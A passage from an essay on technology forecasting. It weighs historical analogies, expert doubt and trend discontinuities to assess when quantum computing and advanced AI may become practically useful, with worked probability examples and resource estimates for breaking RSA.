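| First algorithm on hardware, 1998 | 2001 | 2014 | 2022 |
| Quantum advantage claim, 2019 | 2022 | 2035 | 2043 |
| Error-correction result, 2024 | 2027 | 2040 | 2048 |

Four of the nine dates have already passed without a useful quantum computer. The other five run from 2027 to 2048. Using the microprocessor as the comparison instead of the bomb moves the forecast by 21 years, and counting from 2024 instead of 1998 moves it by 26. The only facts about quantum computing in the table are its three starting dates, so the forecast depends almost entirely on which comparison and starting date the forecaster chooses.

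Three lags are far too few for a confident forecast, even for a more careful forecaster who uses them all together. Suppose that quantum computing's lag comes from the same process that produced the lags of 3, 16 and 24 years. It is then equally likely to hold any of the four places when the lags are ranked by length. It has a one in four chance of being under 3 years and the same chance of being over 24, so there is only a 50% chance that practical use will arrive between 2027 and 2048. With *n* past cases, the chance that the next one falls inside their range is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), and it takes 19 cases to reach 90%. Even this formula overstates the chance, because a table of lags leaves out every technology that never reached practical use.

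New starting events also keep appearing, and a forecaster who counts again from each one never has to admit that a date has passed. In December 2026, Quantinuum (2026) announced what it believes to be the first universal fault-tolerant computation in which graphics chips worked out the error corrections fast enough to guide the calculation as it ran. Counting from that announcement moves the three dates to 2029, 2042 and 2050.

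### Vacuum tube or transistor

Experts who compare quantum computing with the history of classical computing place it at different points in that history. Vasconcelos interviewed William Oliver in autumn 2018, a year before Oliver made his Kitty Hawk comparison. Oliver dated the vacuum tube to 1906, the first computers built from tubes to about 40 years later, the transistor to 1947 and chips with thousands of transistors to the 1970s. He said he had no idea whether superconducting qubits, the tiny electrical circuits that Google and IBM use, were the equivalent of the vacuum tube or the transistor, and that some other technology might replace these qubits in 5 or 10 years.

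The estimated date for a quantum equivalent of the microprocessor shifts by about 40 years depending on whether the superconducting qubit is compared to the transistor or the vacuum tube. Researchers first controlled a superconducting qubit in 1999. The microprocessor arrived in 1971, 24 years after the transistor and 65 years after the vacuum tube, so its quantum equivalent would arrive in 2023 by the first comparison and 2064 by the second.

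Dirk Englund, another MIT professor whom Vasconcelos interviewed for the same article, thought researchers could already make single "quantum transistors" reliably, though they were bulky and hard to manage. A year later Aaronson put the field in its early vacuum tube era. The December 2025 *Science* review, which Oliver wrote with four others, places quantum computing in "an equivalent of the early transistor age". The writers compared different features, error correction in Aaronson's case, so their answers don't show that the field got through 40 years of history in six.

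Awschalom and colleagues use the history of the transistor mainly for advice on how to run research, not to set a date. They recommend "tempering timeline expectations" because it is "not a given" that quantum technologies will develop as classical computing did. In their account, chip research went best when the needs of the whole system determined which materials to look for, as when engineers replaced the silicon dioxide in transistors with hafnium compounds. It went less well when scientists discovered a new material first and then looked for a use. They also credit the industry's habit of publishing its basic science instead of keeping it secret too early. These lessons come from a single successful industry, but a laboratory can try them cheaply.

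The review also rates each kind of quantum hardware on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, using ratings from ChatGPT and Gemini. It warns that a high rating does not mean that only engineering work remains. It would also be unwise to use the ratings to predict when the hardware will reach practical use.

Oliver noted that transistors earned money in other products long before they made good computers. He didn't think superconducting qubits had such side markets, with the possible exception of quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to make very precise measurements. This is a reason to expect a longer lag for qubits than for transistors. By 2025, according to the review, quantum sensing and quantum encryption were moving into real use. But neither needs large quantum computers, so it isn't obvious that their profits will pay for building any.

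### ENIAC and the graphics chip

Holzmann compares present quantum computers with ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s. ENIAC had about 18,000 vacuum tubes, weighed about 30 tons and covered some 170 square metres. Its operators had to configure it by hand for each task, and the failure of one tube could ruin a result. She argues that nobody could have guessed from this how much computers would matter, so the weakness of present quantum computers doesn't show that they will stay weak. She adds that the success of classical computing "was not inevitable".

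Both points are right, but together they give no basis for predicting when practical use will come. If early performance is a poor guide to later impact, a poor early machine could precede a major success or very little. ENIAC is also a poor example of a lag before practical use, because it had almost none. The US Army paid for it to calculate the paths of shells, and its first big job, in December 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. It was slow to set up and unreliable, but people needed its answers and had no faster way to get them. No quantum computer is yet in that position outside physics research.

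Her second example is more useful for timing. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, are chips that do many simple calculations at once. Programs written for ordinary processors mostly work one step at a time, and many of them ran slower on a GPU. The chips became important outside computer games only after people rewrote the algorithms and built programming tools for them. Molecular simulation was an early use, because the forces on many particles are easy to calculate in parallel, and AI came later. Nvidia sold the first chip it called a GPU in 1999 and released its general programming tools in 2007. In 2012, a neural network trained on GPUs won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. The hardware therefore took about 13 years to reach its most important use, even though it was cheap and in mass production the whole time.

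A similar delay could follow the first fault-tolerant quantum computer. The delay would not affect codebreaking, because the algorithm has been ready for decades. It seems much more likely in industrial chemistry, because companies would have to fit a quantum calculation into a process that doesn't use one.

### Aviation in 1906

In July 2026, Aaronson replied to a commenter named Rahul, who had written that quantum computing looked commercially stagnant over the past decade. Aaronson said that someone could have made the same remark about heavier-than-air flight in 1906. It would have been true, since nobody was making money from aeroplanes, but it would have missed that the technology had gone "from basically not working to basically working".

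A technology can advance rapidly before anyone buys it. In 1906, ten years after Lilienthal's fatal crash, the Wrights had a practical aeroplane but had not sold one. They didn't fly at all that year because they were looking for buyers.

Aaronson did not turn his remark into a forecast, and his point doesn't depend on dates. Scheduled passenger flights began 8 years after 1906 and the Atlantic crossing came 5 years later, so the same intervals would put comparable milestones for quantum computing in 2034 and 2039. Rahul compared quantum computing to fusion power and flying cars, which have also made technical progress for decades without becoming businesses. Deciding whether quantum computing in 2026 resembles aviation in 1906 or fusion in most years since 1950 requires examining the quantum computers.

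### What Google's chip did in 2024

In the 2018 interview, Oliver also made a forecast that did not rely on the vacuum tube comparison. He hoped that within five years someone would run the surface code on 17 to 49 superconducting qubits, and that a group of qubits would preserve information for longer than its members could individually. A team at ETH Zurich ran the code on 17 qubits in 2022, and Google ran it on 49 in 2023. Google achieved the second goal about a year late, in an experiment that *Nature* published in December 2024. This is only one forecast, but it was more accurate than any of the dates in the table above.

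In that experiment, Google stored a single logical qubit on Willow, its 105-qubit chip. It tried patches of 17, 49 and 97 qubits. About half of the qubits in each patch held the data. The rest checked their neighbours for signs of error roughly once every microsecond, and a classical program used these checks to work out which errors had probably occurred. The experimenters then read out the data and counted how often the corrected result was wrong. Each increase in patch size cut the error rate by more than half, and the two larger patches had lower error rates than the best single qubit on the chip. Aaronson told Discover that past this point "you should be able to stabilize a qubit indefinitely".

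The result is a better starting point than the 2019 claim, because nearly every plan for a useful machine includes error correction. However, the chip only stored information in the logical qubit and did not compute with it.

The best error rates have since fallen a long way. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Quantinuum's Helios machine, which holds its qubits in electrically charged atoms, stored a logical qubit with about five errors per million rounds of checking. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* gives 772 per million for Google's chip. Quantinuum used patches of 7, 19 and 37 qubits, and each increase in size cut the error rate by a factor of 12 on average.

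The factor of 12 matters more than the record itself. Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits would provide 100 logical ones with an error rate of one in a trillion, and a rough calculation gives a similar number. Dividing five in a million by 12 six or seven times gives about one in a trillion. A patch of size *d* in Quantinuum's type of code needs (3*d*² + 1)/4 qubits, and *d* grows by 2 with each division. Six or seven steps from *d* = 7 lead to *d* = 19 or 21, which requires 271 or 331 qubits per patch, or 27,100 or 33,100 for a hundred patches.

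If the error rate only halves at each step, as it roughly did on Google's chip, reducing it from 772 in a million to one in a trillion takes 30 steps. The resulting distance-67 surface-code patch has 2 × 67² − 1 = 8,977 qubits, so a hundred patches need about 900,000. Google's qubits are much faster than the smaller machine's, though, so the smaller machine would not necessarily finish first.

Both calculations assume that the improvement continues far beyond the sizes anyone has tested. Rare errors across a whole patch could prevent that. Storing quantum information is also easier than computing with it. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who was not involved in the Quantinuum study, called it impressive but said it remained to be seen whether errors would stay as low in more complex operations. In a simple operation between two logical qubits, errors were already about ten times more frequent.

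### An Atlantic that keeps getting narrower

Codebreaking has the clearest finishing event for quantum computing, since a machine can either factor a 2,048-bit key in a reasonable time or not. Researchers have repeatedly published detailed estimates of what that would take:

| Estimate for a 2,048-bit RSA key | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2021 | 20 million | 8 hours |
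| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Cat-qubit design, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The last row comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). Cat qubits are superconducting qubits designed to make one of the two basic kinds of error very rare, so error correction can focus on the other. The same study estimates about 45,000 qubits under less favorable assumptions, and about 611,000 for a version that finishes in 1.25 hours. In March 2026, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) had estimated about 102,000 qubits for a faster version using neutral atoms. It also estimated that breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption, a common alternative to RSA, would take about 26,000. Aaronson called that paper a "bombshell" and told Discover that a year earlier the best estimate would have been in the millions. *Heterogeneous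 architectures enable a 138x reduction in physical qubit requirements* (2026) reduces the number of qubits by combining different kinds of hardware in one machine.

Engineers trying to fly the Atlantic had a fixed target, the roughly 1,900 miles between Newfoundland and Ireland. The number of qubits needed to break an RSA key, however, has fallen almost 900-fold in about five years, mostly because people found better algorithms and error-correcting codes. Even a correct guess about how fast the hardware improves would therefore have given the wrong date for breaking RSA.

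The growth of microprocessors gives one way to estimate the size of this effect. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and an Nvidia chip of 2024 has 208 billion, so the number doubled about every two years. If qubit counts grew at that pace, going from 100 to 20 million would take 35 years, and going from 100 to 22,593 would take 16. The revised estimates therefore shorten the forecast by nearly 20 years without any improvement in the qubits.

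They could also move the other way. The new designs depend on hardware that nobody has built at scale. The neutral-atom design for elliptic-curve keys requires physical error rates of about 0.09% or lower, while Awschalom and colleagues give 0.1% to 0.5% for two-qubit operations on large superconducting chips. Error rates for isolated pairs of qubits are five to ten times lower, so the target isn't absurd, but holding that rate across tens of thousands of qubits would be harder.

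The number of operations required also remains enormous, at billions to trillions in the review's estimate. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) uses as its baseline a factoring circuit with about 6,190 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and it is among the steps that take the most resources to protect from errors. The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026) reports that IBM has so far demonstrated up to 70 logical qubits and 438 "hard operations". Even if each Toffoli gate counts as only one hard operation, the factoring circuit needs about six million times as many as IBM has demonstrated. Error correction could close this gap faster than its size suggests, because each step up in patch size multiplies the length of computation that a machine can manage, but someone first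 has to build a machine with room for patches that large.

### Forecasts from people who inspected the plans

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has been asking engineers rather than historians when quantum computers will become useful. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative examines whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computational value exceeds its cost. It has evaluated more than 20 organisations since mid-2024. In December 2025 its manager, Joe Altepeter, said it was "more likely than not" that someone would make an industrially useful machine, a conclusion he hadn't expected to reach so soon. Jacobs adds in *Quantum computing made measurable progress toward real-world use in 2025* that the reviewers had found "huge obstacles" for every design but nothing that ruled out success.

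The agency has since sounded a little more confident. Altepeter's successor, Micah Stoutimore, said in March that a useful machine by 2033 "now seems likely" (DARPA, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality*, 2026). In October he said "we increasingly expect" one, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. DARPA hasn't published a probability, so outsiders can't tell how much its view has changed. On its own page, DARPA still uses the phrase "more likely than not" and allows that every participant might fail.

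DARPA's reason for its estimate is that the obstacles differ from one technology and company to another. Six companies are now in the final stage. If each has an 11% chance of success and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%. If they all face the same obstacle and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 11%.

The engineering obstacles may well be independent, since a problem with lasers doesn't affect a company that uses superconducting circuits. But DARPA's definition also requires the machine to be worth more than it costs, and if known algorithms have too few valuable uses, as Vladimir and to some extent Holzmann fear, every company has that problem. This shared doubt could easily bring the forecast below "more likely than not". As an illustration, an 80% chance that some machine works and a 60% chance that it then has enough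 valuable uses would give a 48% chance of both.

The judgement of December 2025 was also based mostly on plans. Most of the companies are only beginning the final stage, in which government evaluators work with them to test whether their hardware can be built and run as promised. The judgement still seems much better evidence than any delay between first demonstration and practical use in aviation, because the reviewers assessed the machines in question and could ask about wiring, cooling and error rates.

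The companies' own dates are earlier. IBM expects to deliver its first fault-tolerant computer, Starling, in 2029, and Quantinuum plans to have its Apollo machine ready the same year. But companies raising money have a reason to be optimistic, and a fault-tolerant computer isn't necessarily useful. When IBM announced Starling in 2025, it promised 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations. The study of mixed hardware uses a factoring circuit with 1,399 logical qubits, so even if everything goes to plan, Starling would have about a seventh of the logical qubits that circuit needs.

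FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race* describes a $215 million US Energy Department programme for machines with at least 100 logical qubits, which Darío Gil, the department's undersecretary for science, thinks are possible as early as 2028. The target is 100,000 hard operations by late that year, about 230 times what IBM has demonstrated. Falling far short of that would be a good reason to doubt the 2033 date.

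Others expect a longer wait. The US Government Accountability Office reported in October 2026 that most industry experts expect a machine able to break current encryption, possibly as soon as the 2030s. Becker wrote in May that scientists hope to reach the necessary scale "in the next few decades". These forecasts are compatible with DARPA's, because "more likely than not" allows for almost a 50% chance that a useful machine arrives after 2033 or never.

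## Doubters who were wrong and technologies that did not arrive

Anyone who gives a useful quantum computer only even odds can expect to hear that experts have been wrong before. Experts said that people would never fly and that nobody would get energy from atoms, and events soon refuted them. According to this argument, the experts who now doubt quantum computing or AI therefore deserve little attention. The argument has some force, because the earlier doubters were able people. Lord Kelvin and Ernest Rutherford were among the leading physicists of their time, and Wilbur Wright despaired of flight two years before he achieved it. If they couldn't recognise an invention that was about to arrive, doubters further from the work should do even worse.

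### What the doubters said

Wilbur Wright really did despair in 1901, but his prediction circulates in three versions. In his own account, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he and Orville considered that year's experiments a failure, and he predicted that people would fly one day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. In a Paris speech in November 1908, quoted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he said he had predicted a wait of fifty years. He was 34 in 1901, so these two versions mean much the same. Orville later remembered him saying a thousand years. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission prints Orville's version beside Wilbur's, while Time gives only the thousand years, as fact.

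Wilbur had just spent a summer working on a glider with too little lift. The engineer Octave Chanute, who was also in camp, assured the brothers that nobody had ever got better results, so even the informed people there disagreed. Wilbur's gloom passed quickly. That autumn the brothers found the reason for the missing lift through their own measurements, and they went back to building.

Kelvin's famous line that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible is usually dated to 1895, but nobody seems to have traced it to anything he wrote. He did hold roughly that view. In December 1896 he declined to join the Aeronautical Society, saying he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. In 1902 he told a newspaper that neither balloons nor aeroplanes would ever be a practical success, and he was largely right about balloons but wrong about aeroplanes.

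Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers, explained his doubts about flight in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901. He pointed out that a flying machine twice as large in every direction has four times the wing area but eight times the weight. By the lift formula the Wrights used, the larger machine must fly about 41% faster to stay up and needs about 11 times the power. Newcomb concluded that carrying even one man would take some new metal or new force. His geometry was correct, but the Wrights' petrol engine produced 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds, which was enough to carry one man. In a 1906 book, Newcomb still called long flights impossible with known materials and machinery, although the Wrights had flown 24 miles the year before.

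Rutherford did say "moonshine", according to *The Times* of 12 September 1933. He was talking about getting power by firing protons at atoms to split them. In experiments at the time, about one proton in a hundred million split a lithium nucleus. Each proton carried up to 500,000 electronvolts (a unit of energy), and each split released about 17 million. The experimenters therefore put in about three million times as much energy as they got out. Rutherford was right that nobody would get power that way. He can't have been dismissing nuclear fission, because Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it only in December 1938.

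The market for five computers is the weakest of these stories. People attribute the estimate to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, in 1943, but nobody has found it in his speeches or papers. The likeliest origin is a remark that his son made to IBM's shareholders in 1953. IBM had taken its plans for a new scientific computer to likely customers, expecting five orders, and had come home with 18. Holzmann grants that many such quotations are apocryphal or out of context but thinks they still convey the mood of the period. An invented remark can't do that. The genuine one concerns a single model, and IBM discovered the mistake on its first sales trip. (Charles Duell, the US patent commissioner who supposedly announced in 1899 that everything had already been invented, is innocent too. His report for that year recorded a rise in applications.)

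In some of the sound quotations, the doubter was roughly right about one method but assumed that there was no other. Rutherford made this mistake, and so did the astronomer Lalande, who declared in May 1782 that a man could not rise into the air because he would need enormous wings. Eighteen months later two men rose over Paris in a hot-air balloon. Someone who doubts that noisy quantum chips will ever do useful work could likewise be right, and error-corrected machines could still succeed.

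### When even the insiders can't tell

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues more carefully than the collectors of quotations. He argues that nobody should wait for an unmistakable sign that artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, is close. Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away only two years before he and his brother achieved it. By Yudkowsky's account, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he built the reactor that produced one.

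Yudkowsky thinks that people who say a technology is fifty years away mostly mean that they don't see how to build it, and they would feel the same if it were two years away. He argues that the date also depends on the people who know most, and that everyone else thinks the problem is further from being solved than it is. Researchers also judge difficulty by the tools they have now. He estimated that one graduate student in 2017 could do about as much with neural networks in a week as the whole field could have managed five years earlier.

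He claims that such doubt tells you little either way. People also said that flight was decades away when it really was, he writes, and they "happened to be right".

Yudkowsky's example of Fermi is weaker than it looks. It seems to come from the physicist Leo Szilard's recollection that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it may kill us. The reactor of 1942 doesn't show that Fermi judged badly, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, and he had gone to work on the question at once. Yudkowsky adds that he believes Fermi also said "fifty years" a year later, but that he has lost the citation.

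Yudkowsky also tells of a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that general intelligence was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered, one with a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any and the other with a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. Scores were then 50 to 60%, and a paper from within about six weeks of the conference reported 70%.

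When the two years ended in early 2019, the best scores were still around 70% and robots weren't reliably putting away dishes, so both forecasts were correct. But by the end of 2019 a language model had scored about 90% on the schemas. The researcher would have been wrong about the schemas if he had been asked about a period just one year longer. This supports Yudkowsky's point that doubts about the next ten years need much better grounds than most people have.

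The "fire alarm" in Yudkowsky's title comes from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works because everyone hears it at once and knows they can leave without looking foolish. He expects no such moment for AI, because he thinks every warning sign will be open to dispute.

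Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that alarms don't work like that even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person among actors stayed put even though a real alarm was ringing. She thinks people usually escape danger because somebody mentions a smell, somebody else goes to look, and concern builds. In her example of the ozone layer, a few scientists worried first, the US National Academy of Sciences found their case strong in 1976, and bans on the chemicals responsible followed. She agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people react too little, but she doesn't assume they will keep missing the signs, so she advises them to read the evidence and correct for that bias.

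The history of flight and the reactor mostly supports Grace about insiders. Wilbur Wright's pessimism ended with the measurements of 1901, two years before the powered flight, and even Yudkowsky says that Fermi could see how to build his pile three months ahead. Yudkowsky has the better case about outsiders, because the Manhattan Project was secret and few people believed reports of the Wrights' flights. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird* quotes Orville as writing that "scarcely anyone believed in it" before seeing it. So a doubter's access to the latest results matters as much as reputation. Kelvin, for example, was a great physicist but followed aviation from a distance.

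### How much an expert's doubt should count

An invented example shows what is missing from the stories. Suppose that out of 100 proposed technologies 10 will succeed. Experts doubt 60% of the eventual successes and 90% of the eventual failures:

| | Experts doubt it | Experts don't doubt it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Fails | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Before the experts give their opinion, a technology from this group has a 10% chance of success. That chance falls to 6 in 87, or about 7%, if they doubt it, and rises to 4 in 13, or about 31%, if they don't. The experts in this example doubted most of the technologies that succeeded, so a historian could write a book about their mistakes, but their doubt was still a reason to expect failure.

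In general, expert doubt multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the share of successes that experts doubted and *b* is the share of failures they doubted. Here the result is 1/9 × 0.6/0.9, or odds of 2/27, which is again a chance of about 7%. Doubt is therefore evidence of success only if experts doubt a larger share of successes than of failures. Stories about Kelvin and Newcomb are evidence only about *a*.

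Yudkowsky's argument amounts to saying that *a* and *b* are nearly equal, at least for confident claims about distant dates. If so, a doubter leaves the 10% about where it was. A doubter with a specific and relevant reason might do much better. If such people doubted only 20% of successes and 90% of failures, their doubt would bring the chance down to about 2.4%. (Anyone whose 10% already came from asking experts shouldn't lower it again when one of them repeats the doubt.)

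The stories make doubters look bad because of a selection effect. In the example, experts voiced doubts 87 times and were right 81 times. But people write histories of the technologies that succeeded, so readers of those histories see only the six doubts that were wrong. The aeroplane's doubters are famous because it succeeded. The FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness* quotes *The Washington Post* declaring on Christmas Eve 1897 that "man can't fly". Official histories don't include equally blunt remarks about computers that were never finished.

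### Computers that were going to replace the silicon chip

IBM spent well over a decade working on a superconducting computer. Its switches were Josephson junctions, two superconductors with a very thin insulating layer between them, which work only at a few degrees above absolute zero. They could switch in trillionths of a second and gave off very little heat. The low heat mattered because a computer that completes a step every billionth of a second has to be small, since light travels only 30 centimetres in that time and signals in wires are slower. Fast transistors packed that tightly would overheat. IBM's researchers hoped to fit a processor much faster than any existing mainframe into a box that a person could hold.

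By the early 1980s, IBM's project to build a computer from Josephson junctions reportedly cost about $20 million a year, some of it from the US National Security Agency, and employed more than a hundred people. The junctions worked as switches, but IBM had trouble making fast memory chips from them, and fixing this would have meant more delay. Silicon chips had meanwhile improved so much that most of the expected advantage had gone. IBM stopped in 1983. Japanese researchers carried on and built a small working computer from Josephson junctions around 1990, but by then there was no market for one. Google and IBM now use Josephson junctions in their qubits.

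Japan's Fifth Generation project made larger promises. The government-funded project began in 1982 and aimed to build machines that could reason with facts, understand speech and translate between languages. Their basic step would be the logical inference, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. The target was between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, using many processors in parallel. The plan alarmed other governments, and the United States began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over ten years.

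The Japanese project spent more than 50 billion yen (several hundred million dollars) over about a decade and built parallel machines with hundreds of processors. But ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run the same kind of logic programs at a lower price, and few customers wanted special hardware. Faster inference also didn't solve speech or translation, because nobody could write down all the facts and rules they required. Neural networks, rather than logic machines, later did both jobs well by learning from examples.

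Bubble memory, which Bell Labs developed in the late 1960s, stored each bit as a tiny magnetised spot that moved through a thin film. It had no moving parts and kept its contents without power, and in the 1970s several large chipmakers expected it to replace disks. But the prices of disks and ordinary memory chips fell faster, and most of those companies gave up on bubble memory around 1981. Optical computers were meant to use light instead of electric current. But beams of light pass through each other almost unaffected, so it is hard to make one switch another on and off. Light did replace electric current in long-distance communication, and new companies are trying again to compute with light.

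Most of these projects competed with a technology that kept improving. If silicon chips double in speed every two years, a new device that starts with a 30-fold advantage loses it in about ten years, which isn't long to turn a laboratory switch into a product. Van Meter raised a similar worry about quantum computers. But for some problems a quantum computer's advantage grows with the size of the task, while the devices in these projects offered a fixed advantage. This is a good reason not to expect quantum computing to fail as the Josephson computer did, at least for codebreaking. It doesn't apply where the known quantum advantage is small, and better algorithms can still help ordinary computers.

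### Airships, Concorde and flying cars

Enthusiasts who compare a new technology to the Wright Flyer have chosen one of aviation's successes. Great Aviation Quotes also includes an 1850 prediction by the balloonist John Wise that the next generation would travel anywhere on the globe by balloon at a hundred miles an hour. Passenger airships came close in the 1930s, when the *Graf Zeppelin* carried paying passengers between Germany and Brazil on a regular schedule. In 1937 the *Hindenburg* caught fire in New Jersey, killing 36 people, and faster aeroplanes soon took over the ocean routes.

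Supersonic airliners worked even better. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours and flew paying passengers from 1976 to 2003. In the 1960s American officials expected airlines to buy some 500 supersonic aircraft by 1990, but airlines flew only 14 Concordes. Concorde burned a great deal of fuel for about a hundred seats, and its sonic boom kept it from flying fast over most land. Flying cars have worked too. Molt Taylor's Aerocar flew in 1949 and won government approval in 1956, but he built only six.

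Most of the famous mistaken predictions, such as Kelvin's about aeroplanes, were about whether a technology could work. Many doubts about quantum computing now concern who would pay for the answers, as Holzmann's and the commenter Vladimir's did. Kelvin's error doesn't rebut these doubts, because a technology can work and still lose money. Concorde flew, for example, but someone who predicted that it would never pay for itself would have been right.

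### Doubts and promises about AI

Doubters of AI have sometimes been badly wrong. In 1997, just after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. A computer did so 19 years later. In a 2016 survey, the median estimate among AI researchers was that a machine would take about 34 years to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, compared with 90 for the best student.

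That survey also shows that the researchers' longer forecasts were not firm. Yudkowsky points out that some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. Others were asked a similar question about every occupation and gave a 50% chance within 121 years, so a writer citing expert opinion could have chosen either figure.

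Optimistic predictions have also often been wrong. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they did within five years. Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2021. Some quotations attributed to optimists are of doubtful authenticity too. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

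According to *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* (Jansen, 2022), AI had already been through two cycles of hype that ended in disappointment. The first ended in the early 1970s, after automatic translation, a Cold War priority, came to look hopeless and American funding dried up. The second ended by the early 1990s, and the slump lasted until after the financial crisis of 2008. Those who doubted automatic translation in 1970 were right for decades, but it is now widely available on phones.

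Jansen's own experience shows how quickly such a judgement can become outdated. She studied AI's public claims in the mid-1980s and again around 2000, when she referred to AI in the past tense. When she returned to the subject in 2021, she assumed the field had proved her early scepticism wrong, but found "similar tropes, the same breathless expectancy". Her book came out in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her main subject was how researchers talked about superhuman machines, which had not arrived, so ChatGPT's release doesn't refute her. But a reader who took the book as a forecast that AI would disappoint a third time would have been surprised by the end of the year.

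### Why nobody has a base rate

Historians have no agreed list of every computing paradigm that once looked promising, so they can't count how many succeeded and replace the invented 10% with a real base rate. Many paradigms failed inside companies and left few records. To compile a list, researchers would also have to decide what counts as a paradigm, how promising it had to look, and what counts as a failure, since some technologies, like bubble memory, sold for years in small numbers.

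A rough count shows how much those choices matter. If the transistor, the graphics chip and neural networks count as successes, and the Josephson computer, bubble memory, the Fifth Generation machines and optical computers count as failures, then three of seven succeeded, or 43%. Adding four more candidates that once had serious backers (tunnel diodes, parametrons, logic circuits that ran on jets of fluid, and DNA computing) lowers the rate to three in eleven, or 27%. Someone drawing up the same list in 1995 would have left out the graphics chip, which people then used almost entirely for drawing images, and counted neural networks as a failure, so only one in ten would have succeeded.

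## Whether past technologies improved in sudden jumps

One research group has counted how often technologies departed from their previous trend in a single step, though nobody knows how often promising new kinds of computers succeed. Flight and the atomic bomb are the usual examples of such jumps. The Wrights did not spend years flying powered machines at a fifth of the Flyer's speed, and in 1944 no single bomb could destroy even a tenth of a city. Someone who extended the existing trends by one year in 1902 or 1944 would not have predicted the invention that followed.

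People who think AI might surprise us in the same way often speak of a fast "takeoff", but they define it in different ways. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for the time between human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability, and calls it fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate.

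Governments and researchers could watch gradual progress and adapt to it. A sudden jump would give them less warning, and AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, argues that it would also make it easier for one party to gain a decisive lead.

### Ninety suggestions and 37 trends

AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many of them from a Facebook question, a Quora question and personal contacts. The researchers looked for something measurable that each invention might have improved, and left out many suggestions for lack of data. Grace (2020) reported the results for 37 trends in *Discontinuous progress in history*, though the figure on the project's main page is 38.

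The size of a jump, or discontinuity, is the number of years by which it came early. If a measure stood at *y*₁ in year *t*₁, had been rising by *r* a year, and reached *y*₂ in year *t*₂, the discontinuity is

*D* = (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/*r* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

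For a trend that grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation uses logarithms:

*D* = (ln *y*₂ − ln *y*₁)/*g* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁),

where *g* is the yearly increase in ln *y*. Suppose the measure in the example had climbed from 400 to 600 over the previous century. A straight line through those points rises by 2 units a year and gives 95 years again. A steady percentage gives *g* = ln(1.5)/100, or about 0.4% a year, and the discontinuity shrinks to 66 years.

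AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is at least 100. It calls one robust if, in the researchers' judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out. Ten events were both large and robust:

| Event | Measure | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
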